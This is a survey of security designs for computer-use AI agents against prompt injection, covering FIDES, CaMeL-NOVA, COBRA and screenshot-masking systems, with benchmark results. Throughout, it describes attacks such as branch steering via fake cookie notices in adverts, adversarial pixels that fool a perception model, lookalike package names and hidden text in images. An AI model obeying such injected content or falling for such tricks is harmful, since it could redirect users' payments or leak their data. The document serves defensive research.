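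*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that plans one step at a time. FIDES labels every value trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from an untrusted value is also untrusted. Untrusted values stay hidden in variables. The planner can open one, but the planner's context then becomes untrusted and the policy blocks consequential actions. Alternatively, the planner can query the quarantined model, which can answer only with yes or no, or with one item from a list.

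Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks that agents do through text-based tools. With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary planner. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its policies switched off and none with them on. The researchers had marked every data field used by any attack in the benchmark as untrusted, whereas a real developer would have to guess those fields. The protection also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, from 98.8% for the unprotected planner to 52.5% in banking and from 93.3% to 47.6% in messaging.

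Separating the agents seems to matter more than structuring the data. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) replayed 649 text attacks that had all worked on a single agent running GPT-5-mini. Passing the content on only as structured data cut the success rate to 14.18%, while separating the agents cut it to 0.31%, or two attacks. The attacks were not adapted to the separated agents, so an adaptive attacker might do better. *Twin Agent* (2026) uses a looser separation, in which the exploring agent can send short hints to the acting one. A larger hint budget makes the agent more useful but less secure, and the design has no formal guarantee.

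### Planning before seeing the screen

A computer-use agent is hard to divide this way because it normally chooses each click based on the latest screenshot. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL to the problem in January. Their system, CaMeL-NOVA, relies on the routines for dealing with screens being fairly predictable, even though the screens themselves vary a lot. The privileged model writes a complete program before the agent takes a screenshot, with branches for whatever might appear. Each part of the program observes the screen, verifies a guess about it, and then acts.

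Cookie notices are a good example, since the planner can't know whether a site will show one. A simplified version of the branch looks like this:

```
elements = list_page_elements()
if verify(elements, "a cookie notice is visible"):
    for label in ["Accept all", "I agree", "OK"]:
        point = find(label)
        if point exists:
            click(point)
            if the screen changed: leave the loop
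continue with the invoice
```

The interpreter first gets a list of what is on the page. A quarantined model compares the list with the planner's guess and reports whether they match. If they do, the interpreter tries the labels in turn. For each one, a quarantined vision-language model looks for the button and returns a point, and the interpreter clicks there. If there is no notice, the interpreter skips the block. The privileged model has already finished by this stage and receives no information about which branch the program took.

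Covering so many possibilities makes for long plans.

| Average per plan | CaMeL on AgentDojo | Computer use, basic prompt | CaMeL-NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |

In any given run, about half of a CaMeL-NOVA plan is unused fallbacks, but they are still worth having. On 60 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer jobs, the basic prompt solved 11 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 35, each within three attempts.

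### What five attempts hide

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) as its perception model, it solved 62 of the 109 OSWorld tasks that Claude had solved unprotected in one attempt. But CaMeL-NOVA had five attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if at least one succeeded (pass@5). On its first attempt, it solved 31 tasks, or 28.4%.

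Pass@5 is also a useful measure only if someone can tell which attempt worked and the other four did no harm. That is reasonable to assume for changing a font, but not for approving an invoice. However, the comparison with the unprotected model is somewhat unfair to CaMeL-NOVA. The unprotected model scored 100% on these tasks only because of how the team chose them, and it would probably fail some on a second run.

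The same problem affects the claim that CaMeL-NOVA improves small models by up to 19%. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 24.4% on its own with one attempt and 29.0% inside CaMeL-NOVA with three. On the 339 tasks that OSWorld can score automatically, with one attempt per task in both setups, it solved 60 on its own and 51 inside CaMeL-NOVA.

### What the plan guarantees

CaMeL-NOVA guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent can take only the actions written in the plan, in an order the plan allows, whatever appears on the screen. It does not guarantee that the perception model's reports are true, so an attacker may still influence whether the program takes the cookie branch, where it clicks, and what it reads as the invoice total. Preventing that requires data-flow security.

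The guarantee is also weaker for a computer-use agent than for one that calls named tools. An agent can't make a payment if its plan contains "send email" and no payment tool, but an agent told to click the point that `find` returns could click "Accept all" or "Pay now", depending on the point.

The amount of influence left to an attacker depends partly on how many questions the plan asks. Each yes-or-no answer carries one bit, so $k$ answers can select among at most

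$$\underbrace{2 \times 2 \times \cdots \times 2}_{k} = 2^k$$

paths. Three checks allow up to eight. An average CaMeL-NOVA plan has about 24 branches that depend on a model's report. If each is a yes-or-no check and they all come one after another, there are $2^{24}$, or about 16.8 million, possible paths. If each check runs only when the previous answer was yes, there are 25. Real plans fall somewhere in between, and most of their paths differ only in trivial ways, such as which label found the button. An attacker needs just one harmful path. The bookkeeper's plan has an obvious candidate, since it approves the invoice if the total is £4,180, and a single false "yes" is enough.

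Foerster and colleagues also built a version on FIDES, in which the planner receives each yes-or-no answer before writing the next step. Enough answers could reveal everything on the screen to it, so the researchers capped each run at 70 function calls. At one bit per call, 70 calls carry about as much information as nine typed characters, too little for most written instructions. This version solved a similar share of tasks but used 29.6 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, compared with 1.88 times for CaMeL-NOVA.

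### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues called the remaining attack "branch steering". The attacker deceives the perception model so that execution takes a harmful path the approved plan already contains. Their main example was a fake cookie notice inside an advert. Almost every browsing plan includes an early check for a cookie notice, so the attacker hardly needs to know the user's task. The perception model finds the fake button, the interpreter clicks it as planned, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Advertising networks often check where an advert leads, but the attacker can first send the agent to a harmless site that doesn't make such checks and put a second fake notice there.

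Two experimental defences look for disagreement between sources. In the first, another model compares each proposed click with the page's DOM. In the DOM, a simple image advert sits inside a frame marked "Advertisement", but adverts that contain their own HTML can replace that marker with a cookie frame. The second defence adds a check of the screenshot by a model from a different company.

| Check | Attack tested | Attack runs flagged | Harmless tasks flagged |
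|---|---|---|---|
| DOM | Fake notice in an image advert | 6 of 10 | 4 of 17 |
| DOM and second vision model | Fake notice in an HTML advert | 5 of 10 | 3 of 17 |

Some of the unflagged attacks may have failed anyway, because a few plans searched for a button and an image advert can't contain one. This suggests that having plans search for a particular type of element would be an easy improvement. Nearly all the false alarms were real cookie notices that a checker flagged as fake, so stricter checking would have made the agent less useful.

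The second attack used an advert with pixels optimised against UI-TARS, the open model doing the perception. The user wanted a database of natural products on a drug-information site. The altered advert made UI-TARS return the position of a link to one particular drug and explain that the drug was a natural product. Both the link and the explanation looked legitimate, and neither check caught the attack, even at settings that allowed many false alarms. This was a white-box demonstration that reported no success rate, so it shows that agreement between models can fail, but not how often.

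More serious attacks require the plan to meet more conditions. To redirect a payment, the attacker needs a logged-in user who has already asked for a payment, and must falsify at least two tool reports in a consistent way, such as the recipient and the location of the confirm button. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads and sends something. An agent that approves invoices meets some of these conditions in every plan.

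### Fixing what each branch may do

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues responded in October with COBRA (*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, 2026), which limits what each branch can achieve rather than trying to detect the deception. Before the agent sees any untrusted content, the privileged model writes the plan, and a second call to it lists the websites, operations, tools and values that each branch may use.

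COBRA checks network requests instead of clicks, because a click has no fixed meaning but the request it triggers usually does. When the interpreter enters a branch, COBRA activates that branch's permissions. Ordinary software then checks every outgoing web request and tool call against those permissions, and withdraws them when the branch ends. If the approval branch allows only £4,180 in the amount field, the software blocks a request carrying £4,810, whatever the page displayed.

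The team built STEER-Bench to test this, with 101 tasks and 199 attack cases. None of the attacks succeeded against COBRA, which used GPT-5 as planner and UI-TARS for perception. On the 74 cases that other agents could also run, attacks succeeded 90.5% of the time against an ordinary UI-TARS agent and 87.8% against CaMeL-NOVA. COBRA wrongly blocked 4 of 138 harmless runs, keeping 97% of its usefulness.

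The zero is less conclusive than it looks because the same team designed the attacks around the components it wanted to test. The quality of the limits also depends on the model that writes them. In 28 of 30 cases, COBRA's limits matched the correct ones, which the researchers had worked out by hand. Of the other two, one was too strict and one would have let an unauthorised operation through.

COBRA's protection also depends heavily on whether it has a sitemap, which here means an approved description of the operations a website offers. Without one, COBRA can restrict only which sites the agent contacts. On the web benchmark WASP, this restriction stopped all five attacks that sent data to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With sitemaps, COBRA stopped all 19. Two further attacks depended on the meaning of a permitted comment, which no check on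 the request could judge. Websites rarely publish descriptions of their operations. The COBRA team's tool for generating them covered every operation needed in 18 of 25 browsing tasks, and someone still has to review the results.

Zingrillo and colleagues measured general usefulness on 361 computer tasks, with up to five attempts each. These runs restricted only which sites the agent could contact, so they don't show how much the stricter checks would reduce usefulness.

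| Models | Ordinary agent | COBRA |
|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS alone, or with GPT-5 as COBRA's planner | 23.5% | 36.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 throughout | 51.0% | 38.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 throughout | 42.1% | 25.5% |

The improvement in the top row comes from adding a much stronger model. The other two rows are a fairer comparison, where the same model completes roughly a quarter to two-fifths fewer tasks when the planner is kept away from tool output. Merging five candidate plans into one recovers part of the loss, raising the number of tasks that GPT-5 and UI-TARS solved on the first attempt from 78 to 105.

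COBRA also can't check a value that never appears in a request. Many checkout pages send only an item number and leave the price to the server. If the invoice site's Approve button sends only an invoice number, COBRA has no amount to compare, and the agent again relies on what the perception model read. Programs that send email directly or write to local files also bypass its checks.

### Permissions and human approval

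Limits on the agent's account still apply even when every model in the system has been fooled. If the bookkeeper's agent has no right to change bank details, no text on an invoice can make it do so. But exceptions that look harmless can be dangerous. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes an agent that could email its own user without asking. An injected message could include an image hosted on the attacker's server, and when the user opened the email, loading the image sent data to that server.

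For actions an agent does need, developers often add a confirmation prompt. Willison predicted in 2023 that users would learn to click "OK" as fast as possible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) tested this with 1,053 paid testers doing coding work. Partway through, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

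Anthropic published the study to support replacing the prompts with that classifier, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But the company also found that real users approve 97% of permission prompts, which at least fits the same pattern.

Asking users for approval less often should therefore make each request more useful. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) count the approvals an agent needs. Their agent, Prudentia, takes the policy into account when it plans and asks for approval only when the policy doesn't determine whether it can proceed. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than FIDES. They also point out that earlier tests compared protected agents, which were allowed no approvals, with unprotected agents that ignored the policy. Some of the banking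 tasks that FIDES failed may have needed only one approval from the user.

If a plan needs an important value that no trusted source can supply, COBRA asks the user for it before the run starts. On 11 such tasks, it finished ten when a simulated user typed in the value. When the user instead told it to use the record on file, it stopped safely every time and finished none.

Users seem to review plans more carefully than single actions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them, though some of those rejections will be about quality rather than safety. A CaMeL-NOVA plan also averages 213 lines of code, which few bookkeepers would read, and it lists clicks but not what they will press.

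A short confirmation at the end is easier to read, but it has to show the right figure. If the prompt repeats what the perception model read, the bookkeeper sees "Approve £4,180?" and agrees. To show £4,810, the prompt would have to take the amount from the outgoing request or the supplier's payment record.

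## Tracking which parts of an image can be trusted

A confirmation prompt can show the right figure only if the agent's software knows where each figure came from, which a provenance label records. Software can attach these labels to text and numbers fairly easily, but a screenshot is harder to label because it mixes material from many authors in a single grid of pixels.

### Labels on text and numbers

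Suppose the bookkeeper's agent holds two values, the £4,180 from the purchase order and an account number from the supplier's page. In CaMeL, whose interpreter tracks where values come from, each value's label has two parts. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes them as the set of sources that influenced the value and the set of components that may read it. When a program combines two values, the result inherits the sources of both:

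$$S(f(a,b)) = S(a) \cup S(b)$$

A payment policy could then require that the account number come only from the company's own records. The number from the supplier's page would fail this check, however convincing the page looked.

Labels also have to persist across commands. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, stores each file's label in the file system, where the agent's commands can't change it. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps one running label for a whole computation. Once the program has fetched a page from an untrusted site, writing anywhere that requires the user's level of trust produces an error.

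Language models make tracking harder, because they paraphrase and mix their inputs, and no outside program can tell which input a given word came from. *Kairos* (2026) therefore gives anything the agent writes the merged label of everything it read beforehand. That is safe, but *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) warns that treating all derived content as untrusted could prevent much of an agent's useful work.

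### One label for a whole screenshot

*SAFEFLOW* (2025) gives each piece of information, including screenshots of external websites, the trust level of its source. The agent may read a less trusted item but can't act on it until something verifies it. A screenshot is a single value and gets a single label, so on the invoice page the whole picture, including the Approve button, would be as untrusted as the advert.

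The stricter designs follow Ken Biba's 1977 rule that a trusted component must not read data less trusted than itself, because that data may change what it does. Splitting an agent into privileged and quarantined models applies this rule to text. To apply it to a screenshot, software has to divide the image into trusted and untrusted parts before the privileged model receives it. Three systems from 2026 do this in different ways.

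| | Untrusted content masking | Secure-CUA | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who draws the boundary | The site's owner, in the page's code | Developers, with hand-written rules for each site | A model, with rules over the accessibility tree |
| Web content that no rule covers | Visible | Visible | Black |
| What the planner learns from a hidden region | A yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a list | Nothing directly, since a fixed program uses the answer | Nothing until the value passes a check |

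### Hiding what outsiders wrote

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, July 2026) proposes that site owners mark every region whose content they can't vouch for. A script covers each marked region with a named placeholder, such as "merchant-name:3". The agent still sees the menus and the layout. To learn about a hidden region, the agent sends a quarantined model the placeholder's name, a question and the type of answer it will accept. None of the permitted types can hold a sentence of instructions.

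Labelling GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand took only 15–30 rules per site. On ten purpose-built websites, masked agents completed about as many tasks as unmasked ones but cost 1.05 to 1.84 times as much. When a task needs free text from a hidden region, such as a contributor's name, the user has to approve the text.

None of the team's strengthened WASP attacks succeeded against a masked agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, while 17% succeeded against an unprotected one. When the researchers left only the description that carried the attack uncovered, the success rate rose to 6%. A single missing label therefore removes the guarantee and leaves the agent dependent again on the model's own resistance.

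Typed answers can also be false. Suppose a user asks the agent to invite a colleague to a project called "dotfiles". The agent asks whether each hidden project name in a list is "dotfiles", and a single false "yes" makes it invite the colleague to an attacker's project. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about all the candidates at once and treating two "yes" answers as a sign of tampering.

### Fixing the questions in advance

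With untrusted content masking, the privileged model reads each answer before deciding what to do, so a false answer can influence any later choice. *Secure-CUA*, from October, limits that influence. At each step, the planner looks at the masked screenshot and writes a short program that fixes the questions, the types of answer and what each answer may change. The quarantined model answers only after the program is written, and the planner never sees the result.

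A program that copies the driver's note into a comments field can use the note only as text to type. An instruction in the note to use a different field has no effect, because the program already specifies the field. The program can also handle free text without showing it to the planner, so these tasks don't need the user's approval. Free text made up 47.6% of the answers in the team's tests.

The model that finds the comments field also works from the masked screenshot. The researchers showed why this matters by attacking CaMeL-CUA, as both October studies call Foerster and colleagues' planner-first system. Its vision model still sees the whole page. The plan called for upvoting one forum post, but a fake moderator's notice gave the vision model false coordinates, and in four of five runs the agent downvoted a different post. The program followed its normal branch throughout, so this was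 not branch steering.

On 400 web tasks with no attacker, Secure-CUA succeeded in 53.55% of runs, compared with 55.12% for an unprotected agent and 13.17% for CaMeL-CUA. These are averages over Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Secure-CUA took about three times as long as the unprotected agent. Its security is supported by a proof rather than a test, and the proof assumes that all attacker-controlled content is labeled correctly. Developers wrote the labels by hand, with 18 entries for a forum and 123 for a shop's administration pages.

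### Starting from a black screen

SA-CUA, the system in *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026), blacks out all web content by default and uncovers only what its rules identify as the site operator's. When a rule is missing, the first two systems leave third-party text visible, and that text may contain an instruction. In SA-CUA, a missing rule leaves a button black and the agent may fail its task, which reduces utility but not security. A wrong rule is still dangerous because it can uncover text that should have stayed hidden.

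The rules refer to the accessibility tree, which covers desktop programs as well as web pages. A model writes them in four steps:

1. It gets only the site's address and category, and describes who runs the site and where users can add content.
2. It gets the tree with every name and text replaced by its length, and lists the containers that it thinks belong to the operator.
3. It learns how many elements each rule covers, and revises the list.
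4. It reads the actual text under each rule and drops any rule that covers words the operator didn't write.

Page text can't influence the first three steps. In the fourth, hostile text might persuade the model to keep a bad rule, though it can't add a new one. In testing with GPT-5.6-Luna writing the rules, the fourth step reduced the number of visible pieces of untrusted free text from six to zero.

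SA-CUA reuses the rules on pages of the same type, such as every post in a forum. When the researchers applied rules from a different type of page on the same site, 4.8% of untrusted free text became visible. SA-CUA therefore writes new rules for each new type of page.

It also makes exceptions for the browser's frame, a program's menus and known cookie banners, which stay visible. Short values that match one of 24 patterns, such as prices and dates, stay visible too because they have no room for an instruction. They can still be false evidence, however. A forged invoice total fits the price pattern, so the planner could read it and act on it.

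Before each action, ordinary software checks the position of the click. It blocks clicks in black areas and keystrokes when the selected field is black. The agent can still scroll anywhere.

### Endorsing a package name

Seip and colleagues illustrate the rest of the design with a user who wants a Python package that prints coloured text in the terminal. A forum post recommends one called termcolor, but the post is black, so the planner queries the quarantined model for a package name. The planner receives the answer as a redacted variable, which shows that it contains a package name but hides the name itself. The planner can pass the name to the user as it is, but must endorse it before installing the package.

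Endorsement raises a value from untrusted to trusted after checking it against independent trusted sources. SA-CUA first works out which answers would be acceptable, without looking at the value. Ordinary code then checks for a match. If $T$ is the trusted information and $E(T)$ the set of acceptable answers, a value $v$ becomes trusted only if

$$v \in E(T)$$

Here $T$ might be the user's request, the model's own knowledge or an approved website. In the termcolor example, the planner can list several suitable packages from the model's own knowledge. If the name in the post is on the list, it is passed to the planner, which can then type the installation command. A malicious lookalike would fail the check because its name would not be on the list.

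Asking a second model whether the name is right would be weaker, since a name can be worded to persuade that model. Finding the name in Python's public package index wouldn't be enough either, because anyone can register a name there.

In one test run, a forum thread linked to a copy of a text-editor plugin under an account name one letter away from the real author's. The link conflicted with what the model knew about the plugin. A GitHub search confirmed that the model was right, and the agent installed the genuine plugin.

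Some values appear only in untrusted content, so they can't be checked against another source. When a user asked for a payment to a shop's "correct account number", only the untrusted page contained the number, and SA-CUA couldn't finish the task. If a user asks SA-CUA to follow the instructions on the screen, it has nothing to check those instructions against, so it asks the user for more detail.

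Endorsement also checks the value that the agent read, not what a click will do. An invoice page passes if it shows the expected total, even if its Approve button commits the company to a larger one. SA-CUA doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the operators of approved sites are honest.

### What SA-CUA's tests measured

Seip and colleagues compared two ways of labelling, untrusted content masking and SA-CUA, on 160 hand-labelled screens. On the web pages, when Qwen3.8-27B wrote the rules, untrusted content masking left 44.1% of untrusted free-text elements visible and hid 5.2% of trusted elements. SA-CUA left no untrusted free-text elements visible but hid 76.9% of trusted elements. When GPT-5.6-Luna wrote the rules, untrusted content masking left 36.7% of untrusted free-text elements visible. SA-CUA again left none visible but hid 56.3% of trusted elements.

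The 44.1% figure applies only when a model has to guess the labels. Nikolić and colleagues designed their system mainly for sites whose owners supply them. In their own test of automatic labelling, Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed between 0% and 8.5% of untrusted element types on three sites. Each type counted once, however often it appeared, and they used a narrower definition of untrusted content.

The next table gives the results for whole tasks, with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The second column is the share of tasks in which at least one of three attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent. No attack succeeded against CaMeL-CUA or SA-CUA.

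| Tasks | Attack success, unprotected | Completed, unprotected | Completed, CaMeL-CUA | Completed, SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 from WASP, where the agent can ignore the attack | 4.8% | 81.7% | 61.1% | 88.9% |
| 65 from RedTeamCUA, with the attack mixed into useful instructions | 46.2% | 95.4% | 18.5% | 86.2% |
| 78 in which the attacker replaces a value the task needs | 43.6% | 53.4% | 18.8% | 50.9% |
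| 36 ordinary computer tasks, no attack | – | 58.3% | 8.3% | 30.6% |
| 99 ordinary web tasks, no attack | – | 90.9% | 9.1% | 50.5% |

The 86.2% figure overstates how well SA-CUA would perform in everyday use, because SA-CUA rejected the vaguest requests in that group and the test then automatically supplied a clearer version. On ordinary tasks, SA-CUA completed little more than half as many as the unprotected agent. Email was especially hard, and SA-CUA completed only 8% of the email tasks in the value-replacement group.

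The zero attack success rate was measured on attacks that the researchers wrote in advance and did not adapt to SA-CUA. When they removed endorsement and the click checks but kept the masks, the rate rose to only 1.5% on the RedTeamCUA tasks and 3.8% on the value-replacement tasks. Hiding the attacker's words therefore provided most of the protection in these tests.

The best commercial models may need less help against such attacks. Claude Opus 5, with Anthropic's standard protections, resisted all ten attacks in a set that the team considered hard. Two succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, both of them emails from a lookalike address. SA-CUA uses 7.5 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many if repeated text is counted at its discounted price.

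The guarantee depends on three assumptions. The user has to list trusted sites and contacts, and some entries will be imperfect choices. The tests treated GitHub as an authority, for example, although its users write most of what it hosts. The operators of the listed sites have to be honest and keep attackers out of their own parts of the page. And the accessibility tree has to describe the screen accurately enough.

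Real accessibility trees often don't match the page as displayed. Booking.com leaves the visible price out of its tree and puts a copy for screen readers beside the price. On Amazon, a grid of products appears in the tree beneath a legal disclaimer. Content missing from the tree normally stays black in the image, which is safe. A misplaced box is more dangerous, because uncovering a trusted element could expose untrusted text at the same spot. To prevent this, SA-CUA keeps an area black when the boxes of unrelated elements overlap, and checks that each element lies inside its container.

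### Labelling a page from the top down

A page's code often marks outside content before it appears, with a heading such as "Reviews" or a container named "review-card". *Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses these cues to label a page while the agent works. A model starts at the root of the DOM and labels each element before it can see anything inside. It can't change a label afterwards, and no element can be more trusted than the one that contains it, so a review written to look like a system notice is still treated as a review.

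A second check decides which buttons the task needs. For each button, a model sees only the task, the button and the elements that enclose it, so a hostile review elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. Each element gets the stricter of the two results. Of the 90,408 pieces of outside content examined on 5,664 pages, only 1.2% enclosed something an agent could click or fill in, and 94, about 0.1% of the total, did so without an earlier cue.

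With GPT-5.4-mini as the agent, Prismata cut the average success rate of three pop-up attacks from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without an attack, task completion fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. But Prismata works only on text, and Villa and colleagues leave screenshots for later work.

*Secure-CUA* applies Biba's rule to the model that writes the labels, but only partly to the agent. If the task requires reading reviews, the agent can see them but can't click on them. The paper points out that a hostile review could then steer the agent towards any button the task permits.

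### Labels for decoded images

An image can also contain text that nobody sees until a tool extracts it, for example in metadata or in tiny changes to the pixels of a company logo. *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, October 2026) proposes labelling such text as soon as it is extracted. The proposal uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that agents use to call tools. When a text recogniser or another decoding tool runs, the MCP software marks its output as untrusted and signs the label with a key that the agents don't have. Anything derived from that output is untrusted too.

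The software also keeps its own record of which outputs have entered each agent's context. Before approving a sensitive action, such as sending an email, it checks this record rather than the label the agent presents. A hijacked agent therefore can't get approval by attaching a valid label copied from a harmless value.

On the team's test system, attacks using hidden instructions leaked secrets every time when there was no defence, 62.5% of the time with a keyword scanner, and never with signed labels. Simpler tracking inside one program worked equally well until a label had to pass through a compromised agent, so the signatures matter mainly when several agents exchange results. Strict labelling also blocked some legitimate tasks, but their completion rate rose from 67% to 100% once an audited procedure could upgrade decoded text to trusted.

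The trust label applies to a tool's whole output. If a bookkeeper's agent runs text recognition on a scanned invoice, the printed total and a driver's note are both labeled untrusted, with nothing to tell them apart.

### After a crop, a resize or text recognition

A finer label would be a map that lists everyone who could have influenced each pixel. On the invoice page, the map would list the supplier for the pixels of the total and the advertising network for those of the banner. Each perception tool would then need a rule for updating the map.

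A crop keeps the part of the trust map inside its rectangle, so a crop containing only the total can be trusted more than the whole screenshot. The crop's coordinates also need a trust label, because text in an advert may have persuaded the model to zoom in on a particular figure. In that case, the advertiser influenced which figure the model saw, even though the supplier wrote the figure.

Resizing mixes neighbouring pixels. If $A(i)$ is the set of possible authors of source pixel $i$, and $w_{ji}$ is its weight in output pixel $j$, the new set is

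$$A'(j) = \bigcup_{i:\, w_{ji} \neq 0} A(i)$$

When area averaging turns a 4 by 4 block into one pixel, a single advert pixel in the block puts the advertising network on the list. Untrusted regions therefore spread slightly at their edges each time software shrinks the image.

For text recognition, each word should be labeled with whoever wrote the pixels under it, which requires an engine that returns word positions. The output of a language model that transcribes the whole page is harder to label, because the driver's note could change how the model transcribes the total. Every word would then need the label of the whole page. Secure-CUA reduces this problem by blacking out the other untrusted regions before it runs a query about one of them.

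None of these systems carries such a map through all three steps. The masking systems mostly don't need one, because a crop or resize of an already masked screenshot has no untrusted pixels left. This works only if the tool starts from the masked copy. Anthropic's zoom call seems to capture the display again, so the software would have to mask the new image as well. Flowsh could label a crop that an agent makes with its own code, but only with one label for the whole file, so a crop of the supplier's total would get the same untrusted label as the screenshot it came from.

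### Camera images and scans

A camera frame has no DOM or accessibility tree, so these systems have nothing to apply their rules to. A shop's own sign and a stranger's note beside it are both only pixels. A scanned invoice has the same problem, since the accessibility tree usually lists it as a single image. *Secure-CUA* names robotics as future work and notes that this would first require finding the trust boundaries within a robot's sensor data.

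Endorsement might transfer to robots more easily than masking, because it requires an independent source rather than a boundary in the image. A delivery robot could treat the whole frame as untrusted and check a "road closed" sign against the city's list of closures. No such list would cover a handwritten note about wet paint, so the robot would have to decide from the image alone.
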